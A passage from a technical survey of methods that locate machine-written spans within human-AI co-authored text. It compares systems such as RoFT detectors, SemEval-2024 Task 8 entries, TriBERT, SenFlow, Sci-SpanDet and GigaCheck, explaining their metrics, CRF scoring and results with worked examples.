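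- Accuracy is the share of passages with ŷ = y.
- Soft accuracy is the share with |y − ŷ| ≤ 1.
- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of (y − ŷ)².

Suppose one system finds the exact switch point in nine passages out of ten and is off by seven sentences in the tenth. Its accuracy and soft accuracy are both 90%, and its MSE is 4.9. Another system is off by one sentence every time, so it has an accuracy of 0%, a soft accuracy of 100% and an MSE of 1. Accuracy counts a near miss as wrong, soft accuracy counts a miss of two sentences the same as a miss of eight, and MSE depends heavily on the few largest errors.

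### The first automatic systems

The strongest systems on the original passages used a RoBERTa model retrained to read the whole passage and choose one of ten answers. Other systems relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. A small model such as Microsoft's Phi-1.5 scored every token, and a simple classifier or regression model picked the boundary from the mean and spread of each sentence's scores. A topological method treated the features of 100 neighbouring tokens as a cloud of points and estimated how many dimensions the cloud fills, since machine text typically fills fewer than human text.

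| Method | RoFT accuracy | RoFT soft accuracy | RoFT MSE | RoFT-chatgpt accuracy | RoFT-chatgpt MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa + SEP (a variant) | 49.6% | 79.7% | 2.6 | 54.6% | 3.1 |
| RoBERTa | 46.5% | 74.9% | 3.0 | 39.0% | 3.2 |
| Phi-1.5 perplexity, classifier | 29.7% | 55.0% | 9.5 | 50.8% | 4.6 |
| Phi-1.5 perplexity, regression | 17.1% | 44.6% | 6.1 | 32.0% | 3.1 |
| Topological, 100-token window | 23.5% | 46.3% | 14.1 | 17.3% | 14.5 |
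| Sentence lengths only | 14.6% | 33.4% | 16.6 | 25.7% | 19.0 |
| GPT-4, prompted without training | 6.4% | 22.0% | 27.0 | 9.1% | 24.1 |
| Always "all human" | 15.3% | 25.4% | 27.6 | 13.8% | 26.5 |
| Human players | 22.6% | 40.3% | 13.9 | – | – |

The two Phi-1.5 models in the table rank differently depending on the measure. The classifier has higher accuracy on both datasets, while the regression model has lower MSE because it was trained to minimise squared error. The comparison with people favours the systems, which saw all ten sentences at once and lost no points for guessing early.

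On RoFT-chatgpt, the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5 beat the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, whose best accuracy was 41.5%. Kushnareva and colleagues suggest this is because Phi-1.5 had trained on text from GPT-3.5, the model family that wrote the continuations. The interval detector in *GigaCheck* (2024) later raised accuracy to 65% on RoFT and 68% on RoFT-chatgpt.

The ranking changed when the researchers trained on three RoFT-chatgpt genres and tested on the fourth.

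| Accuracy on the unseen genre | Speeches | Recipes | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 36% | 15% | 38% | 36% |
| Phi-1.5 perplexity, classifier | 52% | 24% | 46% | 56% |
| Topological, 100-token window | 14% | 20% | 17% | 18% |

RoBERTa's accuracy on recipes fell from 54% to 15% when recipes were left out of its training. It tended to label whole recipes as machine-written, perhaps because their numbered steps resemble ChatGPT's lists. On stories, it often put the boundary in the middle of a text written entirely by a person. Human stories tend to have two or three points where the text becomes hard to predict, such as a plot twist, and the drop in perplexity afterwards looks like the start of machine text. The Phi-1.5 classifier was steadier on speeches and stories, but it also lost more than half its accuracy on recipes.

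Detectors also did worse on unfamiliar generators. RoBERTa + SEP scored 46.0% on the generators in its training set, but 8.8% on the small GPT-2 when the researchers left that model out of training. It scored 19.7% on the much stronger GPT-3 model davinci when they left that one out instead. Kushnareva and colleagues conclude that these detectors can fail when machine text is either too good or too bad.

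### The SemEval-2024 contest

SemEval is a recurring series of contests in language processing. In one part of Task 8 in 2024, 30 teams had to find the exact word at which a model took over from a human writer (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, *SemEval-2024 Task 8*, 2024). *M4GT-Bench* (2024) explains that the organisers gave a language model the start of an academic peer review or a student essay and had it write the rest. People wrote between 0% and 50% of the words.

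The 3,649 training texts and 505 development texts were all peer reviews that ChatGPT had continued. The 11,123 test texts also included continuations by Llama 2 models, and 4,000 were student essays continued by GPT-4 or Llama 2. The teams did not know in advance about the new generators or the essays.

SemEval-2024 scored systems by mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance in words between the predicted and true boundaries. Unlike mean squared error, MAE grows in proportion to the distance, so one miss of 100 words adds as much to the total error as ten misses of 10 words. RoFT measures distance in sentences, so its errors are not comparable with those from SemEval-2024.

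*TM-TREK at SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Qu and Meng, 2024) won with two copies of XLNet, a language model from 2019. Each copy labelled every token as human or machine, and the system combined their outputs by voting and placed the boundary where the labels changed. *AIpom at SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Shirnin, Andreev and colleagues, 2024) came second. It trained Mistral-7B to copy out the machine-written part, inserted a marker where that part began, and passed the marked text to two DeBERTa models to refine the estimate of the boundary.

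*DeepPavlov at SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Voznyuk and Konovalov, 2024) describes a system that came seventh with an error of 19.25, and a later version of it beat the winner. Voznyuk and Konovalov made extra training texts by cutting out runs of sentences around each known boundary, which varied the text length and boundary position more.

| System | Main models | MAE, development texts | MAE, test texts |
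|---|---|---|---|
| Voznyuk and Konovalov, after the contest | DeBERTaV3-large | 2.5 | 13.4 |
| Qu and Meng, first place | Two XLNet models | 2.2 | 15.7 |
| Shirnin and colleagues, second place | Mistral-7B and two DeBERTa models | 1.7 | 15.9 |
| Organisers' baseline | Longformer | 4.1 | 21.5 |

All four systems appear to nearly solve the task on the development texts, which resemble the training data, but their errors are five to nine times larger on the test texts. Voznyuk and Konovalov examined the 276 test texts on which their best model missed the switch by more than 100 tokens. Student essays made up 201 of them, or 73%, but only 36% of the test set. Some of the easier texts contained clues unrelated to style. In several, the machine-written part began with three quotation marks or repeated itself in a loop.

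The shift in subject may also have determined who won. Shirnin and colleagues chose their entry by its error on the development texts. One of their alternatives had a slightly higher error on those texts (1.74 against 1.68), but its error of 15.21 on the test texts would have won.

Qu and Meng chose XLNet because it had the lowest error in their own comparison, evidently on the development texts: 2.44 for one copy, against 3.58 for Longformer and 5.91 for BigBird. They suggest that XLNet benefits from its pretraining, in which it learns to use context on both sides by predicting words in many different orders. This explanation is weak, since Longformer and BigBird also use context on both sides. The results are better evidence that the choice of backbone matters than of why it matters. In Voznyuk and Konovalov's tests on identical data, DeBERTaV3-large had an error of 13.4, while RoBERTa-large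 and Longformer-large were both above 20.

With Longformer as the backbone, adding a recurrent layer that reads the tokens in both directions cut the error from 3.58 to 2.73, but adding a conditional random field (CRF), which chooses the best sequence of labels as a whole, raised it to 5.86. Qu and Meng suggest that the two labels don't depend on each other clearly enough for a CRF to help. That explanation is puzzling because the label can change only once in these texts.

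### TriBERT and essays with up to three boundaries

Zeng, Sha and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automatic Boundary Detection for Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Essay in Education*, had already worked on texts with more than one switch. They removed random sentences from essays by American pupils in grades 7 to 10 and asked ChatGPT to fill the gaps. This gave them 17,136 essays with one, two or three switches, starting with either the pupil's writing or ChatGPT's.

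The TriBERT detector starts from a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Training brings the lists for sentences by the same kind of author closer together and pushes the lists for human and machine sentences apart. For every gap between two sentences, TriBERT averages the lists for the p sentences before it and those for the p sentences after it, and measures the distance between the two averages. It proposes the gaps with the largest distances as boundaries.

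Zeng and colleagues scored the K best proposals with

F1@K = 2 × (correct proposals) / (K + number of true boundaries).

The evaluation uses K = 3 proposed boundaries for every essay, so an essay with one true boundary always gets at least two wrong proposals. The best possible score is 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.5 for one true boundary, 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8 for two and 2 × 3 / (3 + 3) = 1.0 for three. Dividing a raw score by the best possible score gives the share of true boundaries that appear among the three proposals.

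| True boundaries | Ceiling | TriBERT's raw F1@3 (p = 2) | Share of true boundaries found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.455 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.692 | 87% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.622 | 62% |

Essays with one boundary are the easiest, although the raw scores make them look hardest. Even the 91% needs some care, because TriBERT had three guesses among about 12 gaps. Random guessing would find the boundary about a quarter of the time. With the dataset's mix of essays, a perfect detector would score about 0.71 overall, so TriBERT's 0.575 is about 81% of the maximum. F1@3 can't measure false alarms on fully human essays, because they would always score zero.

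TriBERT did best with p = 4 on essays with one boundary, p = 2 with two and p = 1 with three. Averaging more sentences gives a steadier estimate of each side, but a wide average near a second boundary mixes human and machine text. TriBERT scored 0.752 on essays with three boundaries, and *GigaCheck* later reached 0.801. On essay topics absent from its training data, TriBERT's overall score fell to 0.510, well above GPTZero's 0.202 and the 0.173 of random guessing.

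### What a single switch leaves out

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the SemEval task covers only texts that start as human writing and switch once to machine writing. *M4GT-Bench* defends this as a compromise, because people often ask a model to finish a text and several switches would leave shorter spans to analyse. In the extreme case, a person adds one word to a machine-written sentence, and a detector has almost no evidence.

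More recent datasets include other patterns. Lekkala, Annepaka and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Detectors*, built 46,830 mixed texts. In 20,000 of them a model continues a person's text, in 16,955 a person's text follows a model's, and in 9,875 the two alternate. Only the first group, 43% of the texts, fits the SemEval pattern.

The 1,000-word example document, in which a model wrote only words 401 to 600, shows the problem with assuming one switch. A detector that correctly places the boundary after word 400 has to label everything after it as machine-written, so it catches all 200 machine words but wrongly flags 400 of the 800 human ones. If it places the boundary at the end of the document, it flags no human words but misses the whole machine passage. The second placement produces fewer wrong labels, 200 against 400, so training to minimise wrong labels would favour missing the insertion.

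If a text can switch between human and machine writing more than once, its labels must mark where each machine-written stretch ends as well as where it starts. *DAMASHA* (2025) puts a pair of tags around every such stretch in its dataset, which includes Reddit posts, news articles and scientific abstracts.

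## SeqXGPT to SenFlow, labelling every sentence or token

Sequence labelling gives every token or sentence its own label, human or machine, so a detector can find any number of machine-written stretches. Each unbroken run of machine labels is a span, and its boundaries are where the labels change. Usually, a backbone and a head first score each unit, and a second step then adjusts the labels so that neighbours agree unless the evidence for a switch is strong.

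The second step matters because a single sentence carries little evidence. A detector that classifies each sentence separately with 95% accuracy still mislabels two or three sentences in a 50-sentence document. Each isolated mistake inside a human-written passage creates a false span with two false boundaries.

### Scoring a whole sequence of labels

A conditional random field (CRF) scores a complete sequence of labels at once. For a document of n sentences with labels y₁ to yₙ, the score is

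s(y) = e₁(y₁) + … + eₙ(yₙ) + T(y₁, y₂) + … + T(yₙ₋₁, yₙ).

The term eᵢ(yᵢ) measures how well label yᵢ fits sentence i, given the network's features for that sentence. T is a small table of learned numbers, one for each pair of neighbouring labels. The probability of a label sequence is exp(s(y)) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all possible sequences. Training raises the probability of the true sequence.

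Suppose a detector judges five sentences separately and gives them probabilities p of 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1 of being machine-written. For each sentence, the human label scores 0 and the machine label scores ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives −2.20, 2.20, −0.85, 2.20 and −2.20. T adds 0.92 when two neighbouring sentences share a label and nothing when they differ. This bonus is realistic because the trained table in the SenFlow detector, described below, favours keeping the same label by a factor of about 2.5, and ln 2.5 is 0.92.

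| Labels (H human, M machine) | Sentence scores | Agreement bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H M H M H | 4.39 | 0 | 4.39 |
| H M M M H | 3.55 | 1.83 | 5.38 |
| H M M M M | 1.35 | 2.75 | 4.10 |
| H H H H H | 0 | 3.67 | 3.67 |

The first row shows the labels from judging each sentence separately. The CRF instead labels sentence 3 machine-written, which lowers the score by 0.85 but removes two switches, raising it by 1.83. The second row has the highest score of all 32 possible sequences and is 2.7 times as probable as the first.

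The same arithmetic can cause human sentences to be labelled as machine-written. A human sentence between two machine-written neighbours is labelled human only if its own odds of being human are better than 2.5², or 6.25 to 1.

A document of 50 sentences has about 10¹⁵ possible label sequences, far too many to score one by one. The Viterbi algorithm instead moves through the document and keeps only the best sequence so far that ends in "human" and the best that ends in "machine". Each new sentence requires four sums.

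### SeqXGPT and essays that people wrote with GPT-3

*SeqXGPT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) started the work on sentence-level detection. Its detector runs a text through open language models, records the log-probability of every word, and treats these values like a sound wave. Convolutional layers pick up local patterns, self-attention layers connect distant parts of the sequence, and the network labels each word. Each sentence then gets the most common label among its words.

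Early tests of such detectors used artificial mixtures with few boundaries between human and machine text. *Detecting AI-Generated Sentences in Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Texts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), from the group that built TriBERT, instead used CoAuthor, a collection of 1,445 stories and essays. Its 63 writers could ask GPT-3 for a sentence at any moment and accept, edit or reject what it suggested. The detectors had to label each sentence as human, machine or a collaboration.

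The researchers compared classifying every sentence separately with classifying longer stretches of text as a whole. For the second strategy, they first cut the text into stretches that seem to have one author. The kappa score measures agreement with the true labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for DeBERTa-v3, the best classifier. The middle strategy in the table uses TriBERT to cut the text at the 20% of candidate boundaries it ranks highest.

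| Average stretch by one author | Share of texts | Sentence by sentence | Cut with TriBERT first | Cut at the true boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 sentences | 46.7% | 0.385 | 0.139 | 0.451 |
| 3 to 6 sentences | 27.9% | 0.399 | 0.245 | 0.518 |
| Over 6 sentences | 25.3% | 0.383 | 0.404 | 0.649 |

Splitting a text before classifying it helps only when the stretches are long. After a false cut, a classifier can still label both of the shorter pieces correctly, because each has one author. But if the segmenter misses a boundary, the stretch has two authors, and any single label for it must be partly wrong. Texts in the first row average nearly 14 boundaries, so a segmenter has many chances to miss one.

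Even with every boundary given, DeBERTa-v3 scored only 0.517 on the whole test set, so finding the boundaries is only part of the problem. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the short stretches and to how people used the suggestions. Writers picked the ones they liked and often edited them, which probably brought the machine's sentences closer to their own style. When judging each sentence separately, SeqXGPT scored 0.352, below DeBERTa-v3's 0.400.

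### SenDetEX and the preceding sentences

SeqXGPT and DeBERTa-v3 judged a sentence from its own words. Jiang, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *SenDetEX*, added information from the sentences before it. Their detector works as follows:

1. A version of LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters reads the sentence and records the probability of each token and the entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about what would come next.
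2. The same model reads the three preceding sentences and writes its own next sentence.
3. The model turns both the original sentence and its own version into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
4. A small network combines all of this into one probability that the sentence is machine-written.

The second step helps because a model's sentence tends to resemble what another model would have written in the same place, while a person's sentence is more likely to differ.

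For training and testing, the researchers replaced about a third of the sentences in 8,558 news articles and stories with sentences from GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. SenDetEX had an F1 between 96.8% and 97.7% on text like its training data, 4.6 to 5.0 points above the better of SeqXGPT and POGER, a detector that uses the probabilities of selected words. Its F1 was still about 95% when it was trained on news and tested on stories, or the reverse. Without the two meaning representations, F1 fell from 97.4% to 94.7% on familiar news and from 95.0% to 90.4% on unfamiliar stories, so context helped more on unfamiliar text.

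There are two reasons to treat the 97% with caution. Jiang and colleagues kept a mixed document only if it was more predictable to a language model than the human original, which makes the machine sentences easier to find for any detector that uses word probabilities. The paper's measures also conflict. It reports an F1 of 97.4% but a Matthews correlation, a measure of agreement between predicted and true labels, of 0.795. With a third of the sentences machine-written, that F1 should correspond to a correlation of about 0.96.

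### MOSAIC, a benchmark with several machine-written blocks

Luo and colleagues built MOSAIC, a benchmark that tests SenFlow more strictly. It has 16,000 documents, half from biomedical abstracts and half from news articles. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the machine sentences in half of each kind, after a hidden reasoning step, and the chat model Kimi K2 wrote them in the rest.

The researchers cut each document to at most 20 sentences and removed about 30% of them, in one, two or three blocks. They gave the model the remaining text with numbered gaps, and it filled each gap with one sentence. They discarded and regenerated any document with a machine sentence under four words or with a length far from the human average. They also required the document's perplexity to stay within 15 points of the original's.

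This perplexity filter is weak because the original documents have an average perplexity between 8 and 10, so a limit of 15 points lets perplexity fall by almost any amount or more than double. Luo and colleagues report that the average gap between original and mixed documents is below 0.4, but differences in opposite directions partly cancel out in that average. Perplexity rose slightly in the DeepSeek documents and fell from 9.51 to 8.17 in the news articles that Kimi completed.

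A simpler clue also survived. The models wrote much shorter sentences than the people around them.

| Subset | Words per human sentence | Words per machine sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.1 | 13.0 |
| Biomedical, Kimi K2 | 27.6 | 18.2 |
| News, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.4 | 12.5 |
| News, Kimi K2 | 23.6 | 16.0 |

All four trained detectors in the study found DeepSeek's sentences easier to detect than Kimi's, which fits the larger gap in length. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Still, a high score on MOSAIC may partly reflect sentence length, a clue that would disappear if a writer asked the model for longer sentences.

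### How SenFlow combines the sentences

SenFlow runs the whole document once through Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with LoRA so that its word predictions resemble those of the generators. For each sentence, it combines a representation of the meaning with the token probabilities and entropies into one vector.

A graph network then links each sentence to its neighbours up to two places away and to the three most similar sentences elsewhere in the document, and mixes the numbers of linked sentences. The learned weights were 83% for the position links and 17% for the similarity links. After three rounds of mixing, a CRF assigns the labels.

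The next table gives the average macro-F1 in three tests. In the first, the training and test documents share subjects and generators. In the other two, either the generator or the subject was absent from training.

| Detector | Familiar text | New generator | New subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqXGPT | 0.806 | 0.736 | 0.762 |
| SenDetEX | 0.924 | 0.854 | 0.769 |
| SenFlow | 0.940 | 0.868 | 0.811 |

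SenFlow leads SenDetEX by under two points in the first two tests and by about four in the third. SenDetEX's own score varied by more than that between tests. It kept an F1 of about 95% on new subjects in its creators' test, but on MOSAIC it scored barely higher than SeqXGPT.

Removing the graph network lowered SenFlow's score on familiar text from 0.940 to 0.922, slightly below SenDetEX. Removing the CRF lowered it to 0.931, so the CRF helps a little and much of the agreement between neighbours comes from the graph network. A CRF made one of the SemEval systems worse, so its value evidently depends on the layers before it.

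The machine sentences in MOSAIC always come in blocks, which suits a detector built on the assumption that neighbouring sentences usually share a label. Luo and colleagues address this by showing that SenFlow beats SenDetEX by 1.6 to 2.4 points whether a document has one, two or three blocks. That doesn't fully resolve the concern, because a single block of about six sentences is the pattern that suits SenFlow best. The scattered single sentences common in CoAuthor would be a harder test. Every MOSAIC document also has roughly the same share of machine text, so the results don't show how SenFlow handles a document that is 5% or 70% machine-written.

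### When a block runs past its end

One news article in MOSAIC shows how SenFlow can fail. A language model had written sentences 2, 3 and 10 of the ten-sentence text. SenFlow marked 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10 as machine-written, so it missed sentence 2 and extended the block over three human sentences. Luo and colleagues attribute the overrun to the CRF's preference for coherent labels.

The CRF formula suggests a more specific cause. Moving the end of a block by one sentence leaves the number of switches unchanged, so the agreement bonus has no effect on it. Filling the gap between two nearby machine-looking stretches removes two switches, so the bonus favours doing so. SenDetEX, which has no CRF, also wrongly marked sentences 5 and 6. If SenFlow's sentence scores also pointed to machine writing in those two, the bonus would have favoured marking sentence 4 as well, joining them to sentence 3. On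 this reading, the CRF added one of the three false labels, and the other two came from the sentence scores, which the graph network had already blended with their neighbours'.

In another article, sentences 5, 8 and 9 were machine-written. SenFlow labelled all ten sentences correctly, while SenDetEX labelled two short human sentences as machine-written and missed sentence 9. Over the whole benchmark, SenFlow's largest gain was on machine sentences that follow a human one, where its error rate was 5.7 points lower than SenDetEX's. SenFlow also marked an average of 3.53 switches per document, closer to the true average of 3.36 than SenDetEX's 3.80.

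### Scores for whole spans

A person who wants to know which paragraph a model wrote needs correct spans, but a detector can score well on sentences or tokens even when its spans fit badly. *DAMASHA* scores the spans directly, counting a true machine-written span as found if some predicted span overlaps it with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least a chosen value. Its best detector labelled 98.28% of tokens correctly but found only 45.7% of the spans at an IoU of 0.3, a lenient requirement.

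The example document shows how such figures can occur together. Suppose a detector marks words 401 to 600 correctly except for words 450, 500 and 550, which it labels human. It gets 99.7% of the document's words right. But it splits the span into four pieces of about 50 words, each with an IoU of about 0.25, so none counts as a match. The CRF is meant to join such pieces, but it doesn't always succeed. In *DAMASHA*, a RoBERTa model with a CRF found 32% of the true spans, but only 0.5% of the spans it marked were right, which suggests heavy fragmentation.

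The best detector combines RoBERTa and the newer model ModernBERT with a CRF and a component called Info-Mask. Info-Mask computes five properties of each token, such as how predictable it is, its part of speech and how varied the nearby vocabulary is. It combines them into one weight that strengthens or weakens the token's features before the CRF labels it. At an IoU of 0.3, Info-Mask raised the share of spans found from 42% to 45%, compared with 31.5% for SeqXGPT.

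The gap between the combined detector and SeqXGPT widens as the required overlap increases. At an IoU of 0.9, the combined detector found 37.2% of the spans and SeqXGPT found 15.0%. The test data came from 671,013 texts: 95,859 originals, including the TriBERT essays and the SemEval peer reviews, and six altered copies of each. When the researchers left one of the three newest generators out of training, the combined detector still found 40% to 44% of the spans at an IoU of 0.3.

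### Sci-SpanDet and the sections of a paper

A methods section reads differently from an introduction, whoever wrote it. Sci-SpanDet, from Yin and Wang's *Span-level Detection of AI-generated Scientific Text via Contrastive Learning and Structural Calibration* (2025), accounts for this by representing each paragraph as a weighted mix of the paragraph itself, the paragraphs on either side, and its section. The best weights were about 0.75 for the paragraph and 0.15 for its neighbours, leaving 0.10 for the section. During training, the detector learns to place human and machine paragraphs from the same section far apart, so that it compares methods paragraphs with other methods paragraphs.

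Sci-SpanDet then labels each token as the beginning of a machine-written span, the inside of one, or human. Its CRF rules out an "inside" label straight after a human one. Two more heads estimate the probability that a token starts or ends a span, the idea that GigaCheck's interval detector uses without token labels. For a candidate span from token b to token e, the combined score is

Σ log P(token t is inside) + φ log P(b is a start) + φ log P(e is an end),

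where the sum runs over every token in the span and φ sets the influence of the boundary heads. If two candidates overlap too much, the detector keeps the one with the higher score.

Each term in the sum is negative, so extending a span lowers its sum. If every token in a 200-token span has a probability of 0.95, the sum for the full span is 5.1 lower than for its first half. With φ = 1, the boundary head must assign the true end about 170 times the probability of the midpoint to make up the difference.

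Yin and Wang tested the system on 100,000 samples of scientific text that models from four families had polished, paraphrased or rewritten. Its span-level F1 was 74.4%, compared with 66.3% for SeqXGPT and 68.4% for a detector built to find paraphrased passages. Removing the component that learns section style lowered the system's F1 to 70.2%. The F1 for machine text was highest in introductions, at 83.2%, and lowest in methods sections, at 78.8%. The system needs correct section labels, which journals can usually supply but student essays lack.

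### Smoothing token scores without labelled examples

SenFlow, DAMASHA's detector and Sci-SpanDet all need labelled mixed texts for training. *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need them. It starts from the token scores that a document-level detector normally adds up. The default detector is AdaDetectGPT, a relative of Fast-DetectGPT that has learned from whole documents which word probabilities separate human from machine text.

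One token's score is too noisy to use alone, so the method averages it with its neighbours' scores. With a bandwidth of k, the smoothed score of token t is

Ŝₜ = Σ wᵣ Sₜ₊ᵣ, with wᵣ = (k + 1 − |r|) / (k + 1)²,

where r runs from −k to k. The weights form a triangle. With k = 7, the token's own score has a weight of 8/64, the next token on each side 7/64, and so on down to 1/64.

The choice of width involves the same trade-off as in TriBERT, between noise and text by the other author. Lu and colleagues prove a bound that contains both effects:

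mean squared error ≤ Δ²π² + 2κσ² / n.

Δ is the gap between the average scores of machine and human tokens, and π is the share of the weight that falls on tokens by the other author. The noise in a single score has variance σ², κ grows with the correlation between the scores of nearby tokens, and n is the effective number of tokens in the average.

Take word 590 of the example document, ten words before the machine passage ends.

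| Words in the average | Weights | Weight on human words (π) | Effective tokens (n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Equal | 0% | 15 |
| 15 | Triangular | 0% | 12 |
| 63 | Equal | 33% | 63 |
| 63 | Triangular | 23% | 48 |

Widening the triangular-weighted average from 15 to 63 words cuts the noise term to a quarter, but it pulls the score 23% of the way towards the human average. The wide average would not shift the score this way in the middle of the passage, so the best width differs from word to word.

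The method therefore chooses a width for each token by Lepski's rule. It computes the smoothed score at several widths, starting with the narrowest, and puts a margin of error around each. The rule accepts a wider average as long as all the ranges so far share at least one value, because the differences could then be noise. It stops when they no longer share one, since the wider window has probably crossed a boundary. Lu and colleagues prove that the result is nearly as accurate as the best fixed width among those tried. The proof assumes that token scores are independent given who wrote each token, which is only roughly true of real prose.

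Most of the improvement comes from simple averaging. On stories with sections written by Google's small Gemma model, the median AUROC for ranking tokens within a document was 0.600 with raw scores and 0.878 with an equally weighted average over 15 tokens. Triangular weights raised it to 0.908, and adaptive widths to 0.918. Every block of eight sentences in these texts had a human opening and a machine continuation.

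With newer generators from Google, xAI and Anthropic, the method's median AUROC was between 0.842 and 0.887, the best result in eight of nine tests. On CoAuthor it scored 0.765. TriBERT came second with 0.703, and a DeBERTa model trained to label tokens scored 0.491, no better than guessing. The comparison puts the trained detectors at a disadvantage because the researchers trained them only on restaurant and shop reviews that GPT-5 nano had continued. It is a fair test of how well they transfer to unfamiliar text, but it doesn't show how well they could do with suitable training data.

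AUROC within a document also doesn't measure how accurately the method labels tokens in the end. To assign labels, the method splits a document's smoothed scores into two groups, choosing the split with the least variation within the groups. Any text with varying scores can be split this way, so this rule alone would mark some words in a wholly human essay. The researchers' public website marked nothing in the original abstract of a famous computer vision paper, so it presumably applies a further check. When GPT-5 rewrote the second half of that abstract, the site labelled 204 of 216 tokens correctly. All 12 errors were human tokens marked as machine-written, about 9% of the human text.

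### What edits do to the labels

People often edit machine-generated text, sometimes to avoid detection. When Jiang and colleagues automatically changed single words, SenDetEX's F1 fell from 97.4% to about 95%, and when they rewrote whole sentences, it fell to about 94%. SeqXGPT's F1 fell further, from 91.2% to about 88% and 86% respectively. The researchers attribute SenDetEX's smaller drop to its use of context, since editing a sentence does not change what a model would write after the preceding ones. This advantage should shrink when the preceding sentences are edited too.

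Sci-SpanDet, which had trained on similarly rewritten text, had an F1 for machine text between 0.78 and 0.81 across four levels of rewriting, from under 10% of the text to over 30%. Results in *DAMASHA* show why such training matters. Its best detector found only 31% to 36% of the spans when tested on each kind of surface edit separately. After training on texts that combined all the edits, it found 33% of the spans in texts with just one kind. Training on the separate kinds and testing on the combination worked better, at 42%.

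Luo and colleagues did not test paraphrased or human-edited text, so SenFlow's lead on MOSAIC applies only to sentences left exactly as the models wrote them.

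## GigaCheck, one language model with a classifier and a span detector

SenFlow, DAMASHA's detector and the token-smoothing method all score small units of text and then turn the scores into spans. GigaCheck, built by researchers at SaluteDev in Tashkent, outputs the start and end of each machine-written stretch directly, without labelling smaller units first. Yin and Wang list this kind of span extraction as the main alternative to sequence labelling. GigaCheck also has a whole-passage classifier that starts from the same language model, so it seems useful for comparing whole-passage classification with span detection.

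### What the two heads share

*GigaCheck* fine-tunes Mistral-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters, using LoRA. The researchers adapt only two of the weight matrices in each attention layer and use added matrices of rank 8, so they train about 3.4 million parameters, or 0.05% of the model. They chose LoRA because most of their datasets are small, and light tuning often generalises better than full retraining when data is limited.

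The classifier resembles Pangram's and has a two-layer head trained together with the LoRA matrices. For the span detector, GigaCheck tunes a separate copy of Mistral to sort texts into human, machine and collaborative. It then freezes that copy, saves the copy's features for every token, and trains the span detector on them. Training in stages is faster, and the language model and the span detector need different amounts of training.

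In GigaCheck's experiments, the two heads share a starting model and a recipe but not a set of tuned weights, although the paper says the same tuned backbone serves both. The researchers tuned a separate copy of the model for each classification dataset. For span detection on RoFT, where a person always writes the opening, they tuned Mistral to separate human texts from co-written ones. For the TriBERT essays, they used Mistral as released because they thought the dataset was too small for tuning.

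### Treating a passage as an object in a picture

The span detector comes from image recognition. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced DETR, a network that finds the objects in a photograph and draws a box around each. Text has only one dimension, so GigaCheck describes a machine-written stretch by its centre c and its width w, both as fractions of the text's length. In the 1,000-word example document, where a model wrote words 401 to 600, the true span has c = 0.5 and w = 0.2. GigaCheck counts characters, but the example uses words for simplicity.

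The detector works in four steps:

1. The frozen language model computes features for every token. A small encoder shrinks them and mixes in context from the whole text, including the later words that Mistral's left-to-right features leave out.
2. The detector starts with a fixed number N of queries. A query is a slot for one possible span, and it begins as a guessed centre and width. Training sets these starting guesses, which are the same for every document.
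3. Three decoder layers refine the guesses. At each layer, a query picks up information from the text features and outputs a correction: (c, w) becomes (c + Δc, w + Δw).
4. After the last layer, each query gives a centre, a width and a confidence p that a machine wrote the span. The operator keeps the spans whose confidence exceeds a chosen cut.

In *DAB-DETR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) developed the layer-by-layer refinement for images. They used explicit box coordinates as queries, which sped up DETR's slow training.

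Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely a predicted span matches the true one. It is the number of words the two spans share divided by the number they cover together. Suppose the detector's final answer for the example document is words 420 to 610, and the true span is words 401 to 600. The spans share words 420 to 600, which is 181 words, and together they cover words 401 to 610, which is 210. The IoU is 181/210, or about 0.86. The table uses invented corrections to show how a query might reach this answer.

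| Stage | Centre | Width | Words covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 0.700 | 0.400 | 501–900 | 0.20 |
| After layer 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 451–750 | 0.43 |
| After layer 2 | 0.540 | 0.230 | 426–655 | 0.69 |
| After layer 3 | 0.5145 | 0.191 | 420–610 | 0.86 |

A token labeller that misses words 450, 500 and 550 breaks this span into four pieces. An interval detector avoids these gaps because one query predicts the whole span, but it can still split the span if two queries each predict part of it.

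GigaCheck can report at most as many spans as it has queries. *Understanding differences in applying DETR to natural and medical images* (2024) explains that image detectors use far more queries than a picture could have objects. GigaCheck uses 18 queries for the TriBERT essays, which have at most two machine-written stretches, but only one for RoFT, where no text has more than one such stretch. That choice fits the detector to the format of the test, so it could never report a second span.

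### How the detector learns

In training, each prediction needs a target. *Hausdorff Distance Matching with Adaptive Query Denoising for Rotated Detection Transformer* (2023) notes that other object detectors assign several predictions to one true object, which leads to duplicates. DETR and its descendants instead use the Hungarian algorithm to pair predictions with true spans one to one. The algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total score, where a pair scores higher if the prediction is confident and close to the true span.

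Take a text with two machine-written spans, X and Y, and three predictions:

| Prediction | Cost with X | Cost with Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The Hungarian algorithm matches A with X and B with Y, for a total of 0.5. Prediction C has no match, so training lowers its confidence. Choosing the lowest-value pair first would instead match B with X and C with Y, for a total of 0.9.

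Three losses then measure how far each prediction is from its target.

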